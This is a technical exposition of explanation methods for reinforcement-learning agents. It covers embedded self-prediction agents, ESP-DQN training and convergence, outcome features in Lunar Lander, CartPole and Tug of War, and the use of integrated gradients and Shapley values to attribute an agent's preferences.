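A lander might coast because its network underestimates how much a burn would help it land. An accurate general value function (GVF) trained alongside that network would predict the true benefit of the burn, so its predictions would not explain why the lander coasted.

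Simulating the future when someone asks for an explanation has the same weakness. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, describe a method of this kind. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the agent's values for the actions the user suggested:

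$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

where $Q_t$ holds the agent's own values and $Q_I$ the bonus. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the alternative policy gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. The method then simulates both policies, translates the simulated states into terms such as "next to the monster", and reports the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other.

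In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants preferred explanations of whole policies to explanations of single actions. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the best single action may have been too obvious to need explaining in such a simple grid.

This method works on an already trained agent and lets the user ask about a whole course of action. But the simulation needs a model of the environment, and running it can take a lot of computation. Ruggeri and colleagues criticise the method for requiring a fully known model and following only the most likely future. The original paper allows a learned model and a range of possible futures, though its explanations use a single path. Neither option resolves Lin and colleagues' objection.

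It is also impossible in general to work backwards from action values to the predicted future they are based on. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove this in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with an agent that can take either of two routes, each leading to a reward of 2. The value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent will take, so the route cannot be worked out from the value.

One solution is to record the expected future during training. For each action value, the agent keeps a "belief map" of how often it expects to visit every state and take every action there, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates the action value, it updates the map to match. If both start at zero and are stored in tables, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding the results gives exactly the agent's action value at every stage of training.

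Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The agent's map overestimated the risk of going bust after drawing a card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. Simulating its games would have hidden this mistake, because the simulations would have shown the real risk.

Belief maps therefore fit the agent's values more closely than simulations do, although the agent never uses the maps to choose an action. The match is no longer guaranteed for neural networks, because their random starting weights make the maps and values differ from the start. A map with an entry for every state and action also becomes very large in a complex environment.

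### The embedded self-prediction model

The embedded self-prediction (ESP) model of Lin and colleagues puts the predictions inside the agent. One neural network takes in a state and an action and outputs a GVF for each outcome feature. A second network, called the combining function, turns those GVFs into an action value:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat C\bigl(\hat Q_F(s,a)\bigr)$$

Because $\hat C$ receives only the predictions, two actions with identical predictions must have identical values. Any preference between two actions must therefore come from a difference between their predictions.

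The model is self-predicting because its GVFs predict what will happen under the policy they help determine. For example, a prediction of how long a cart's pole will lean left depends on which way the agent will push the cart. The agent chooses those pushes using action values computed from its predictions. If the combining function changes, the agent may act differently, and its old predictions may be wrong.

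Reward decomposition is a special case in which the features are the reward components and the combining function adds them up. ESP also allows non-linear combinations, which are useful when a feature's importance depends on context. In a war game, 30 points of damage to a base may matter little if the base has 100 points of health left, but decide the game if it has 25.

The model can be trivial in two cases. If the GVF discount factor is zero, the predictions cover only the current step, so the combining function receives the features themselves. If the reward is the only feature, the GVF can be the action value itself, and the explanation has a single entry.

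### Training with ESP-DQN

Lin and colleagues train both networks with ESP-DQN, a modification of the DQN algorithm. At each step the agent stores the state, the action, the reward $r$, the features $F$ and the next state $s'$ in a large replay buffer. Each round of training uses a random batch of these stored steps, so that the networks don't learn only from a run of nearly identical states.

The algorithm also keeps an older copy of each network, called a target network. These copies, written with a prime, supply the estimates of what will follow the next state. For each stored step, the target networks first pick the next action:

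$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat Q'(s',a')$$

The algorithm then computes two losses:

$$L_F = \bigl\lVert F + \gamma \hat Q_F'(s',\hat a) - \hat Q_F(s,a)\bigr\rVert^2$$

$$L_C = \bigl(r + \beta \hat Q'(s',\hat a) - \hat C(\hat Q_F(s,a))\bigr)^2$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor for reward. The loss $L_F$ changes only the weights of the GVF network, $\theta_F$. The loss $L_C$ changes only the weights of the combining function, $\theta_C$, and treats the predictions as fixed inputs. If the step ended the attempt, the targets are just $F$ and $r$, because nothing follows.

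Suppose a lander fires its main engine for one frame and receives a reward of $-0.3$, and both discount factors are 0.99. For the next state, the target networks predict 4 more discounted frames of firing and a value of 60. The target for the fuel prediction is $1 + 0.99 \times 4 = 4.96$, and the target for the action value is $-0.3 + 0.99 \times 60 = 59.1$. If the current outputs are 4.5 and 62, training raises the fuel prediction by adjusting $\theta_F$ and lowers the action value by adjusting $\theta_C$.

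The algorithm updates the target networks to match the current ones either all at once or gradually. In Tug of War, the strategy game that Lin and colleagues built for their study, it copied the current weights every 6,000 steps. In Lunar Lander and CartPole, it moved the target weights a small fraction of the way toward the current weights at every step. Both methods keep the targets fairly stable while the networks learn, which makes the circular definition easier to handle.

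Keeping the two updates separate also preserves the meaning of the predictions. If $L_C$ could change $\theta_F$, training might alter the "fuel" output to carry any information that helped predict reward, and the label would no longer be accurate.

Concept bottleneck models, which are usually image classifiers, first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to choose a label. A concept's output can also carry information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that learning the concepts and the final task together caused significant leakage. ESP-DQN removes the incentive for leakage that joint learning creates, though its combining function might still use patterns in the predictions' errors.

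### What the convergence theorem covers

Lin and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the algorithm, ESP-Table, finds the best policy under certain conditions. It stores the GVFs in a table with one entry for each state-action pair, and replaces the combining network with a second table. Since GVFs can take any value, a rule such as rounding assigns each list of predictions to one of a finite number of entries in the second table.

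The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. Ordinary Q-learning needs the same condition.
- A sufficiently small change in the predictions does not move them to a different entry in the second table.
- If two state-action pairs share an entry after their GVFs have been updated with the Bellman equation, their action values must also be equal after the corresponding update. Lin and colleagues call this Bellman sufficiency.
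- The target tables stay fixed for long enough between updates.

The policy then converges to the best one with probability 1, and the GVFs end up as close as desired to their true values under that policy, provided the interval between target updates is long enough.

The proof works because the targets are fixed during each interval. Once the GVFs have nearly stopped changing, each state-action pair keeps the same entry in the second table, so the action values can settle too. Each interval therefore approximates one step of value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy.

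Bellman sufficiency is a demanding condition because the features must capture every difference that affects the action values, and this must hold for any values the tables might contain during learning. The second condition should be read as applying only to the values on which the GVFs settle, which is all the proof needs. If it applied to every possible list of numbers, the second table could have only one entry, because a tiny change near a boundary between entries would always cross it.

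The proof also assumes that there is only one best policy. If two routes are equally good, as in the example from Yau and colleagues, the agent might keep switching between them, and its GVFs would have no single set of values to converge to.

None of this guarantees that ESP-DQN will work with neural networks, where changing the output for one state can also change it for many others. Ordinary DQN has no general guarantee either. It is not known whether even ESP-Table converges when the targets change after every update.

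### Choosing outcome features

Because rewards can arrive during an attempt or at its end, Lin and colleagues suggest that designers generally include features for both. Terminal features describe how the attempt ended, such as whether the rocket landed safely. Pre-terminal features describe what happens along the way and usually come from the variables the environment already uses to represent its state or calculate its reward.

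If a variable has a few meaningful ranges, a feature can equal 1 whenever the variable is in a given range. Its GVF then predicts how long the variable will stay there. If the variable has no meaningful ranges, the feature can be the change in the variable at each step, and its GVF predicts the total future change.

For Lunar Lander, the main version of the agent had seven pre-terminal features (distance to the pad, velocity, tilt, contact for each leg, and use of the main and side engines) and one terminal feature, a safe landing. For CartPole, one version used eight indicators for safe or unsafe ranges of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Another used twelve features: eight for changes to the left or right in those four variables, and four for how the attempt ended.

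Discounting makes these predictions harder to read than their names suggest. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying in a range for 100 steps gives a GVF of about 63, while staying there for 500 steps gives about 99. A lander that moved one unit closer to the pad at each of 100 steps would have a distance GVF of about −63 rather than −100. Like reward components, GVFs also don't show when an outcome will happen, unless the designer splits them by time step, as Ruggeri and colleagues do.

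### Tug of War

Lunar Lander and CartPole have only a few variables and actions. For a harder test, Lin and colleagues built Tug of War, a two-player game that runs on the StarCraft II engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Before every 30-second wave, a player chooses a lane and spends money on buildings there. Each building produces one soldier per wave, and the soldiers march towards the enemy and fight automatically.

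Of the three types of soldier, Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings, and Banelings beat Marines. Players can also save up for as many as three Pylons, expensive buildings that increase their income. Destroying either enemy base wins the game. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

The agent receives 1 point for a win and nothing otherwise, so it may make 40 decisions before it gets any reward. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, report that the number of possible purchases ranges from tens to tens of thousands, depending on the player's money. Both players can see everything except how much money the other has saved.

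One ESP agent had 17 outcome features. Twelve measured the damage each type of soldier did to each of the four bases. Four indicated which base had the lowest health at the end, and one indicated whether the game reached 40 waves. The discount factor was 0.9999 and there were at most 40 decisions, so discounting barely affects these predictions.

Another agent had 131 features. The added features included future income, the number of soldiers produced, where surviving soldiers would be on the map, and how much damage each type of soldier would do to every other type.

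### How well the agents learned

Lin and colleagues compared ESP-DQN with two ordinary agents. "DQN-full" had the same two-part network but received no outcome features and trained only on reward. "Vanilla DQN" left out the GVF network and fed the state directly into the other part. They trained every agent ten times from different random starting points.

In CartPole and Lunar Lander, all the agents performed about equally well by the end of training and needed about the same amount of experience to reach their peak. Predicting the features therefore didn't noticeably reduce performance on these tasks.

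In Tug of War, the ESP agents did as well as the ordinary ones or better. The 17-feature agent consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100% and learned more steadily than the 131-feature agent. DQN-full consistently failed to learn when its middle layer had 17 outputs, and with 131 it learned more slowly than ESP-DQN.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a bottleneck of 17 numbers was too narrow for DQN-full. That can't be the whole explanation, because the successful ESP agent had the same bottleneck, but it learned from the damage in every wave, while DQN-full learned only from the final result. Because of this extra information, the comparison doesn't show that ESP learns better from reward alone.

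The win rates are for games against the one opponent the agents trained against, a fairly strong program that had learned by self-play. They don't show how well the agents would do against an unfamiliar strategy.

The researchers checked the predictions by taking states that the agent reached in play, trying every action in each, and simulating the agent's policy from there to measure how much of each feature actually accumulated. The average squared error was small by the end of training in all three environments. In CartPole, the error rose sharply before falling. An untrained agent drops the pole almost immediately, so its short future is easy to predict. Prediction becomes harder once the agent learns to balance the pole.

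A small average error can hide bad predictions for particular features or in states the agent seldom reaches. Some of these errors are easy to spot without a simulation because the features have plain meanings. For example, the 131-feature agent sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving soldiers. Lam and colleagues later found a similar fault in a Tug of War agent that planned with a learned model of the game. The model predicted that a badly damaged base would recover some health, which the rules do not allow.

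### Features that people must supply

A drawback of ESP is that someone has to choose the features and measure them at every step of training. Lin and colleagues argue that the explanations will often be worth this effort, since many applications already have suitable variables. This is convincing for simulators and machines with good instruments, but less so for a robot that has only camera images and no ready-made measurement of "distance to the nearest person". Their own experiments were unusually favourable, since two of the tasks came with readable variables and they designed the third themselves.

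Work on concept bottlenecks suggests that the labelling may be practical even with images. Earlier concept-bottleneck agents needed concept labels for every state during training, often millions of them. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to 500 labels or fewer in three environments and 5,000 or fewer in two harder ones, without reducing the agents' performance. The method trains several networks to recognise the concepts and requests labels for the states where their predictions differ most. It repeats this during training because the agent reaches new states as it improves. Using GPT-4o to provide the labels worked in some environments but not in others.

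These concepts describe the current state, such as the position of a ball. An ESP designer could turn them into outcome features by measuring how they change from one step to the next, but mistakes in recognising the concepts would carry over into the GVFs.

An agent can also define its own GVFs. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* describes agents that learn which predictions will help them master their main task. People then don't have to choose the features, but they may not be able to understand the predictions, because these are selected for their usefulness to the agent.

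A designer who chooses features by hand may also leave out an important one. The effect on an ESP agent depends on whether the other features can substitute for it. Suppose the missing feature is a safe landing. Safe landings usually end with both legs on the ground, so the combining function can learn to give leg contact much of the value of landing. The agent may fly just as well, and the contributions may still add up exactly to the preference, but the explanation will credit leg contact with points that come from landing safely.

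If no other feature can substitute for a missing one, the agent itself performs worse. Suppose one action leads to smooth ground and another to a crater where a crash is likely, but the predicted features are the same for both. The combining function must give the two actions the same value, so the agent cannot learn to avoid the crater.

Concept bottleneck models show both effects. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage occurs when the named concepts don't fully determine the answer, which is usually the case in practice. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) trained classifiers with some concepts missing. When training put little weight on predicting the remaining concepts correctly, leakage kept the classifiers about as accurate as those with a complete set, but accuracy fell when the weight was high. ESP-DQN is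 closer to the high-weight case because the reward never changes its GVF network. A missing feature is therefore more likely to lead to poor play than to leakage.

Missing concepts can also limit the benefit of correcting a model's concepts by hand. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that several bird classifiers failed to improve when given corrected values for an incomplete set of concepts. With a complete set of 112, all of them improved, though some only slightly. For classifiers like these, a list of concepts doesn't reliably show what determines the answer.

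In Tug of War, the agent with 17 features performed no worse than the one with 131, and it learned more steadily. Damage to the bases and the way the game ends were apparently enough for choosing good moves against that opponent. But the 17 features don't include money, so if the agent buys little now to save for more damage later, its explanation can show the predicted damage but not the saving that makes it possible.

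## Dividing a preference among predicted consequences

An embedded self-prediction (ESP) agent predicts a list of outcome features for each action, then computes the action's value from that list with a combining function $\hat C$. To explain why it prefers the chosen action $a$ to a contrast action $b$, we can start from the difference between their lists, $\Delta = X_a - X_b$. This shows how the agent expects the two futures to differ, but not how much each difference matters to the choice, which depends on $\hat C$.

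If $\hat C$ is a weighted sum, as with successor features, feature $i$ contributes its weight times its difference, $w_i \Delta_i$, and these contributions add up to the preference. This doesn't work when $\hat C$ is non-linear, because it then has no fixed weights.

Suppose an agent in a war game predicts $e$, the share of the enemy base's health that it will destroy, and $d$, the share of its own base's health that it will lose. Its combining function is $C = e(1-d)$, which is high only if the agent does a lot of damage and suffers little. In one state it makes these invented predictions:

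| | Enemy damage $e$ | Own damage $d$ | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Action $b$ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Difference | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.09 |

The extra damage to the enemy favours $a$, and the extra damage to the agent's own base counts against it. The size of each effect depends on the order in which we change the predictions. If we start from $b$'s predictions and change $e$ first, the value rises by 0.45, and changing $d$ then lowers it by 0.36. If we change $d$ first, the value falls by 0.16, and changing $e$ then raises it by 0.25. Both orders give a total of 0.09, but the gain from enemy damage is almost twice as large in the first because damaging the enemy is worth more to this agent when its own base is healthy.

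Using the gradient of $C$ as the weights doesn't work either. The gradient at $a$ gives contributions of +0.25 and −0.36, which add up to −0.11 and would mean the agent prefers $b$. The gradient at $b$ gives +0.45 and −0.16, a total of +0.29.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the slope at a single point, and the slope can change greatly between two points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

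Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the change in the input. In this example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so $x$ gets the full credit of 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method mainly to networks that process images and text, with a neutral input such as a black image as the baseline. Lin and colleagues apply it to an ESP agent's combining function, and use the contrast action's predictions as the baseline. The weight of feature $i$ is then

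$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial x_i}\bigl(X_b + \alpha\,(X_a - X_b)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

and its contribution to the preference is $\theta_i \Delta_i$.

To prove that the contributions add up to the preference, let $g(\alpha) = \hat C(X_b + \alpha \Delta)$ be the value at each point on the line. Then $g(0) = \hat Q(s,b)$ and $g(1) = \hat Q(s,a)$. By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is the sum of the partial derivatives of $\hat C$, each multiplied by its $\Delta_i$. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives

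$$\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,b) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i \Delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \sum_i \theta_i \Delta_i.$$

Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the preference in this way.

In the war game, the line is given by $e = 0.4 + 0.5\alpha$ and $d = 0.1 + 0.4\alpha$. The partial derivative for enemy damage is $1 - d$, which averages 0.7 along the line, so its contribution is $0.7 \times 0.5 = +0.35$. The partial derivative for own damage is $-e$, which averages −0.65, so its contribution is $-0.65 \times 0.4 = -0.26$. The two contributions add up to 0.09, as they should.

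The proof requires the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line. Many neural networks have kinks, where the slope changes suddenly, but a line usually crosses these only at isolated points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an exception. If the function is the larger of two features and both rise together from 0 to 1, the whole line lies on a kink and the integral doesn't exist. Decision trees cause a different problem because their output changes only in jumps and the gradient is zero everywhere else. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, describe a version of the method that also assigns credit for the jumps.

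For a neural network, a computer approximates the integral by a sum. Lin and colleagues used 30 steps for all their agents. The formula of Sundararajan and colleagues takes the gradient at the end of each step:

$$\theta_i \approx \frac{1}{30} \sum_{k=1}^{30} \frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(X_b + \tfrac{k}{30}(X_a - X_b)\Bigr)$$

In the war game this gives contributions of +0.347 and −0.263, which add up to 0.083 instead of 0.090. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step would give the exact answer here, because both partial derivatives change at a constant rate along the line.

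Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is too far off. The check matters most when two actions are nearly tied, because an error of 0.007 that barely affects a preference of 0.09 could reverse the sign of a preference of 0.005.

### The contrast action as the baseline

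Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients is often difficult. If the baseline is a black image, dark pixels get no credit even when they are important to the classifier. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) calls this problem baseline blindness. It is also hard to justify one neutral image over another.

An explanation of a preference avoids this difficulty because the user's question supplies the baseline. Someone who asks "why $a$ rather than $b$?" wants to know about the differences between the two actions, so a feature with the same prediction for both should get zero. But that feature can still affect the other contributions. If both actions led to the loss of half the agent's own base, own damage would get zero, and the list of contributions would not show that this loss had halved the value of each point of enemy damage.

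Another method is to explain each action against a fixed baseline, such as a prediction of zero for every feature, and subtract the results. These contributions also add up to the preference. In the war game, they are +0.295 for enemy damage and −0.205 for own damage. However, this method can assign a contribution to a feature that the agent predicts to be the same for both actions. Suppose the agent predicts $d = 0.5$ for both actions, and $e = 0.9$ for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$. Subtraction gives +0.375 for enemy damage and −0.125 for own damage, whereas using $b$ as the baseline attributes the entire preference of 0.25 to enemy damage.

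*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) explains that subtracting in this way fails because it follows the function from $b$ to zero and then from zero to $a$, ignoring how the function behaves between $b$ and $a$. Subtraction was harmless for Shapley values of state features because the two action values were different functions of the same state, whereas here they are the same function applied to two different lists of predictions.

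### Several sound answers

Soundness alone doesn't determine the contributions. Take the combining function $C = x^2 y$, and suppose the agent predicts $(1,1)$ for the contrast action and $(3,2)$ for the chosen one. The values are 1 and 18, so the preference is 17. Crediting $x$ with +20 and $y$ with −3 would meet the definition of soundness, although raising $y$ can only increase the value. More sensible methods also disagree:

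| Method | Contribution of $x$ | Contribution of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change $x$ first, then $y$ | 8 | 9 |
| Change $y$ first, then $x$ | 16 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 12 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.67 | 4.33 |

Each Shapley value in the table is the average of the two values above it. A feature that has not yet been changed keeps its value from the contrast action, so this version doesn't need to average over other states.

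Each method corresponds to one or more routes between two opposite corners of a box. One corner holds the predictions for the contrast action, and the other holds those for the chosen action. Integrated gradients follow the diagonal, along which all features change together. With $n$ features, Shapley values average over the $n!$ routes along the edges in which each feature changes completely before the next begins.

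The two methods are closely related. According to Sun and Sundararajan, if we divide each feature's change into many small steps and take the steps of all the features in random order, the routes cluster around the diagonal, and the average attribution approaches the one from integrated gradients. Economists know integrated gradients as Aumann–Shapley pricing, a 1974 method for dividing shared costs.

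It is possible to find exactly where the 0.67 points of disagreement come from. Write $u = x - 1$ and $v = y - 1$ for the changes from the contrast action. Then

$$x^2 y = 1 + 2u + u^2 + v + 2uv + u^2 v.$$

Here $u = 2$ and $v = 1$. The terms that contain only $u$ sum to 8, and both methods credit them to $x$. The term $v$ equals 1, and both credit it to $y$. The term $2uv$ equals 4, and both split it equally. The last term, $u^2 v$, also equals 4. Shapley values split it equally too, but integrated gradients divide it in proportion to the exponents, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show, so $x$ gets two thirds and $y$ one third.

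In the war game, the only shared term is a simple product of the two changes, so the Shapley values are also +0.35 and −0.26. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the methods always agree if the function is a sum of single-feature functions and products in which no feature has a power above 1. For any other function, they disagree on some predictions. A trained neural network is very unlikely to have this form.

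### Reasons to choose one method

Sundararajan and colleagues originally argued that integrated gradients are the only single-path method that treats symmetric features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples. A method can use a path that is straight whenever two features share the same start and end values, as the symmetry condition requires, and bends otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four corrected results, each of which adds a less common requirement that only integrated gradients satisfy along with the others. They also think it unlikely that any one method is best for every purpose.

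One of these requirements, proportionality, suits some outcome features very well. If the value depends only on the sum of several features, their contributions should be proportional to their sizes. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the example of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with a baseline of zero and an input of $(5,1)$. Integrated gradients divide the total of 216 into 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46.

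In Tug of War, three features predict the damage three types of soldier will do to the same base. If only the total damage affects the outcome, a point of damage from Marines should receive as much credit as a point from Banelings. Integrated gradients guarantee this. But there is little reason to want equal credit per unit for features that differ in kind, such as fuel and the chance of a safe landing.

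The corresponding requirement for Shapley values is demand monotonicity. If raising a feature never lowers the value, then raising it should never reduce that feature's credit. Integrated gradients can violate this. Imagine an agent that values a position by the health of its weaker base, so that $C = \min(x_1, x_2)$, and a contrast action that leaves both bases with zero. If the chosen action leaves them with 1 and 3, integrated gradients credit the whole increase of 1 to the first base, because it is the weaker one all along the line. If the first base instead ends up with 4, the value rises to 3, but the first base's credit falls from 1 to 0. Its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 1.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi discuss a similar case with inputs of 5 and 1, but their Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 are wrong. Both should be 0.5.)

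Shapley values are also less sensitive to how the designer measures a feature. Both methods give the same result if a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ward and colleagues point out that Shapley values also stay the same under non-linear conversions, which bend the straight line that integrated gradients follow. For example, a designer could replace $x$ in $x^2 y$ with $z = x^2$. The function becomes $zy$, the two predictions become $(1,1)$ and $(9,2)$, and every action keeps its value. The Shapley values are still 12 and 5, but the integrated gradients change from 12.67 and 4.33 to 12 and 5.

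In practice, the choice between the two methods may depend on how much computation each needs. With 131 features, exact Shapley values would require evaluating the combining function on about $2.7 \times 10^{39}$ combinations of old and new predictions, while integrated gradients need only 30 gradients. Random sampling can make Shapley values feasible to compute, but it adds its own error.

### What soundness doesn't guarantee

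Lin and colleagues describe sound explanations as certificates for the agent's preferences. These explanations certify only the arithmetic. The contributions add up to the gap between the two action values, and their sum is positive exactly when the agent prefers $a$.

The predictions may still be wrong, as they were for the lander that underestimated the benefit of a burn. If the agent would really lose 0.8 of its base by taking action $a$, instead of 0.5, the combining function would give $a$ a value of only 0.18, and $b$ would be the better choice. The explanation would still list +0.35 and −0.26. The combining function could also be wrong, for instance if it gave too little weight to the agent's own base, and the contributions would still add up.

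A contribution also differs from the effect of changing something. According to the combining function, a shield that kept the agent's own damage at 0.1 would raise the value of $a$ by 0.36, from 0.45 to 0.81, whereas the contribution of own damage is −0.26. The contribution is smaller in size because it averages over points on the line where the agent has done less damage to the enemy, and so has less to gain from a healthy base. In a real game, a shield might also free soldiers to attack and so change the other prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), identifies confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation. It adds that attributions become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that are true even less often.

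The contributions depend on the combining function's gradients at points between the two sets of predictions, even though their total depends only on the two ends. An ESP agent's predictions are averages over possible futures, so the halfway point is what the agent should predict if it tossed a coin to choose between $a$ and $b$. In the war game, this point is $(0.65, 0.3)$. If the two action values are right, the coin toss is worth 0.405, halfway between them, but the combining function gives 0.455, which is more than either action is worth. Training fits the function only to predictions for single actions, and may have included none near this point, so nothing ensures that its values or gradients there are sensible.

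The edge routes behind Shapley values can pass through combinations of predictions that the network can't produce. In the 17-feature version of Tug of War, four of the predictions are the probabilities that each of the four bases will be the weakest at the end, and the network's design forces them to add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for one action, and 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 for the other. At every point on the straight line between them, the probabilities still add up to 1, but changing only the first gives a total of 0.4, and changing only the second gives 1.6. Ward and colleagues prefer the straight line for a similar reason, since it almost always stays closer to the data that the model learned from. In their experiments with missing data, Shapley values could be less consistent than attributions from the straight line.

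Some researchers have tried to improve on the straight line with image generators, which produce curved paths through more realistic pictures. Kavak and Wachinger tested this with two image classifiers on three sets of images. When they straightened the curved paths without moving the endpoints, the attributions stayed as good or improved. Averaging over several random baselines helped much more.

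These results suggest that a more realistic path isn't necessarily a better one, but they aren't conclusive for ESP agents, whose combining functions have far fewer inputs than an image classifier. Averaging over random baselines isn't a suitable fix here, because it would replace the contrast action that the user asked about.

### Shortening a list of 131 contributions

Lin and colleagues had to split the explanations of their 131-feature Tug of War agent into 11 groups of bars to display them. To shorten an explanation, they use the contributions $\theta_i \Delta_i$ to compute a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the war game, the MSX is enemy damage alone, because its contribution of 0.35 is greater than the disadvantages' total of 0.26.

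In one state, the 131-feature agent faced a strong attack in the bottom lane. It preferred to buy eight buildings there that produce Marines rather than five that produce Banelings. The main item in the MSX was damage to the agent's bottom base from enemy Immortals. The agent predicted none if it bought the Marine buildings and some if it bought the Baneling buildings. This makes sense, because Marines beat Immortals and Banelings lose to them.

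The full list also showed that the number of Marines contributed almost nothing to the preference, even though the agent expected to produce more of them after buying the Marine buildings. The damage they would do counted in favour of the purchase, though less than the protection of the agent's own base. Marines that survived near the enemy's base also counted in favour, while those that survived further back counted slightly against, perhaps because they were too far away to threaten the enemy's base.

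A short explanation omits most of this, including every disadvantage. When the Lunar Lander agent preferred its main engine to its left engine, the MSX contained only landing, although predicted velocity was also a major reason. A short explanation can also hide faults in the agent. The 131-feature agent sometimes predicted negative numbers of soldiers, but someone who read only about damage to the base would have no reason to suspect it.

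The MSX also depends on the attribution method. With a third feature $z$, the function in the earlier example becomes $C = x^2 y - z$. If $z$ is 0 for the contrast action and 12.5 for the chosen one, the preference is 4.5, and $z$ contributes −12.5 under either method. Integrated gradients give $x$ 12.67, so $x$ alone is the MSX. The Shapley value of $x$ is only 12, so the MSX must also include $y$.

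In this case, calling $x$ sufficient is misleading. If $y$ had stayed at 1, as it is for the contrast action, the chosen action would have been worth $9 - 12.5 = -3.5$. The contrast action is worth 1, so the agent would have chosen it instead. This cannot happen with a weighted sum, where the advantages in an MSX would preserve the preference even if all the other advantages disappeared. With a non-linear combining function, part of the credit that $x$ receives can depend on the change in $y$.

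## How attributions reveal misjudged trade-offs

When an agent makes a bad choice, attributions can help an engineer find what went wrong in the calculation. An ESP agent predicts several outcome features for each action and combines the predictions into an action value, so a bad choice can have three causes: the agent predicted a consequence wrongly, it gave too much or too little weight to a correct prediction, or the choice had a consequence that no feature measures.

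### Telling the three faults apart

In the war game, the agent valued actions with the combining function $C = e(1-d)$, where $e$ is the predicted fraction of the enemy's base destroyed and $d$ is the predicted fraction of its own base lost. It valued action $a$ at 0.45 ($e = 0.9$, $d = 0.5$) and action $b$ at 0.36 ($e = 0.4$, $d = 0.1$).

An engineer can check the predictions by simulating each action many times from the same state. If the agent really loses 0.8 of its base when it takes $a$, the value of $a$ drops to 0.18 and the preference changes from +0.09 to −0.18. The contribution of own damage goes from −0.26 to −0.455. The agent predicted the enemy damage correctly, but the contribution of that damage also falls, from +0.35 to +0.275, because hurting the enemy is worth less to an agent that has lost most of its own base.

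The simulated agent has to follow its own policy because its predictions are about what happens under that policy. If a stronger player took over after the first move, they might keep the damage down to 0.5, which would make the wrong prediction look right.

Now suppose the simulations confirm all four predictions, but the agent wins only 30% of games after $a$ and 36% after $b$. If action values are meant to be chances of winning, 0.45 was too high for $a$. The engineer can inspect the weights, which average 0.7 for enemy damage and −0.65 for own damage between these two sets of predictions. One point of damage to the agent's own base is therefore offset by about 0.93 points of damage to the enemy's, and someone who knows the game can judge whether that rate is sensible. Looking only at the contributions is not enough, because a small contribution may mean either that a feature has little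 weight or that the agent predicts the same value for it after both actions.

A missing feature causes the same symptoms as a bad weight, since in both cases the predictions are correct but the value is wrong. To tell them apart, the engineer can compare the real results of many choices for which the agent predicted 0.9 and 0.5. If the agent wins about 30% of the games regardless of other conditions, the combining function has learned the wrong number. If it instead wins 45% of the games when it has money left and 30% when it has none, no combining function that receives only $e$ and $d$ can give the right value for both groups, so the agent needs a feature for money.

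Averages can also hide a consequence. One action might always destroy half the base, while another destroys nothing half the time and the whole base the other half. The prediction is 0.5 for both, although the second action may lose the game. If the reward also ignores this consequence, the returns will look fine, and only someone watching what happens will notice. *What's a Good Prediction?* (2020) makes the related point that a more accurate general value function does not necessarily help an agent learn its main task.

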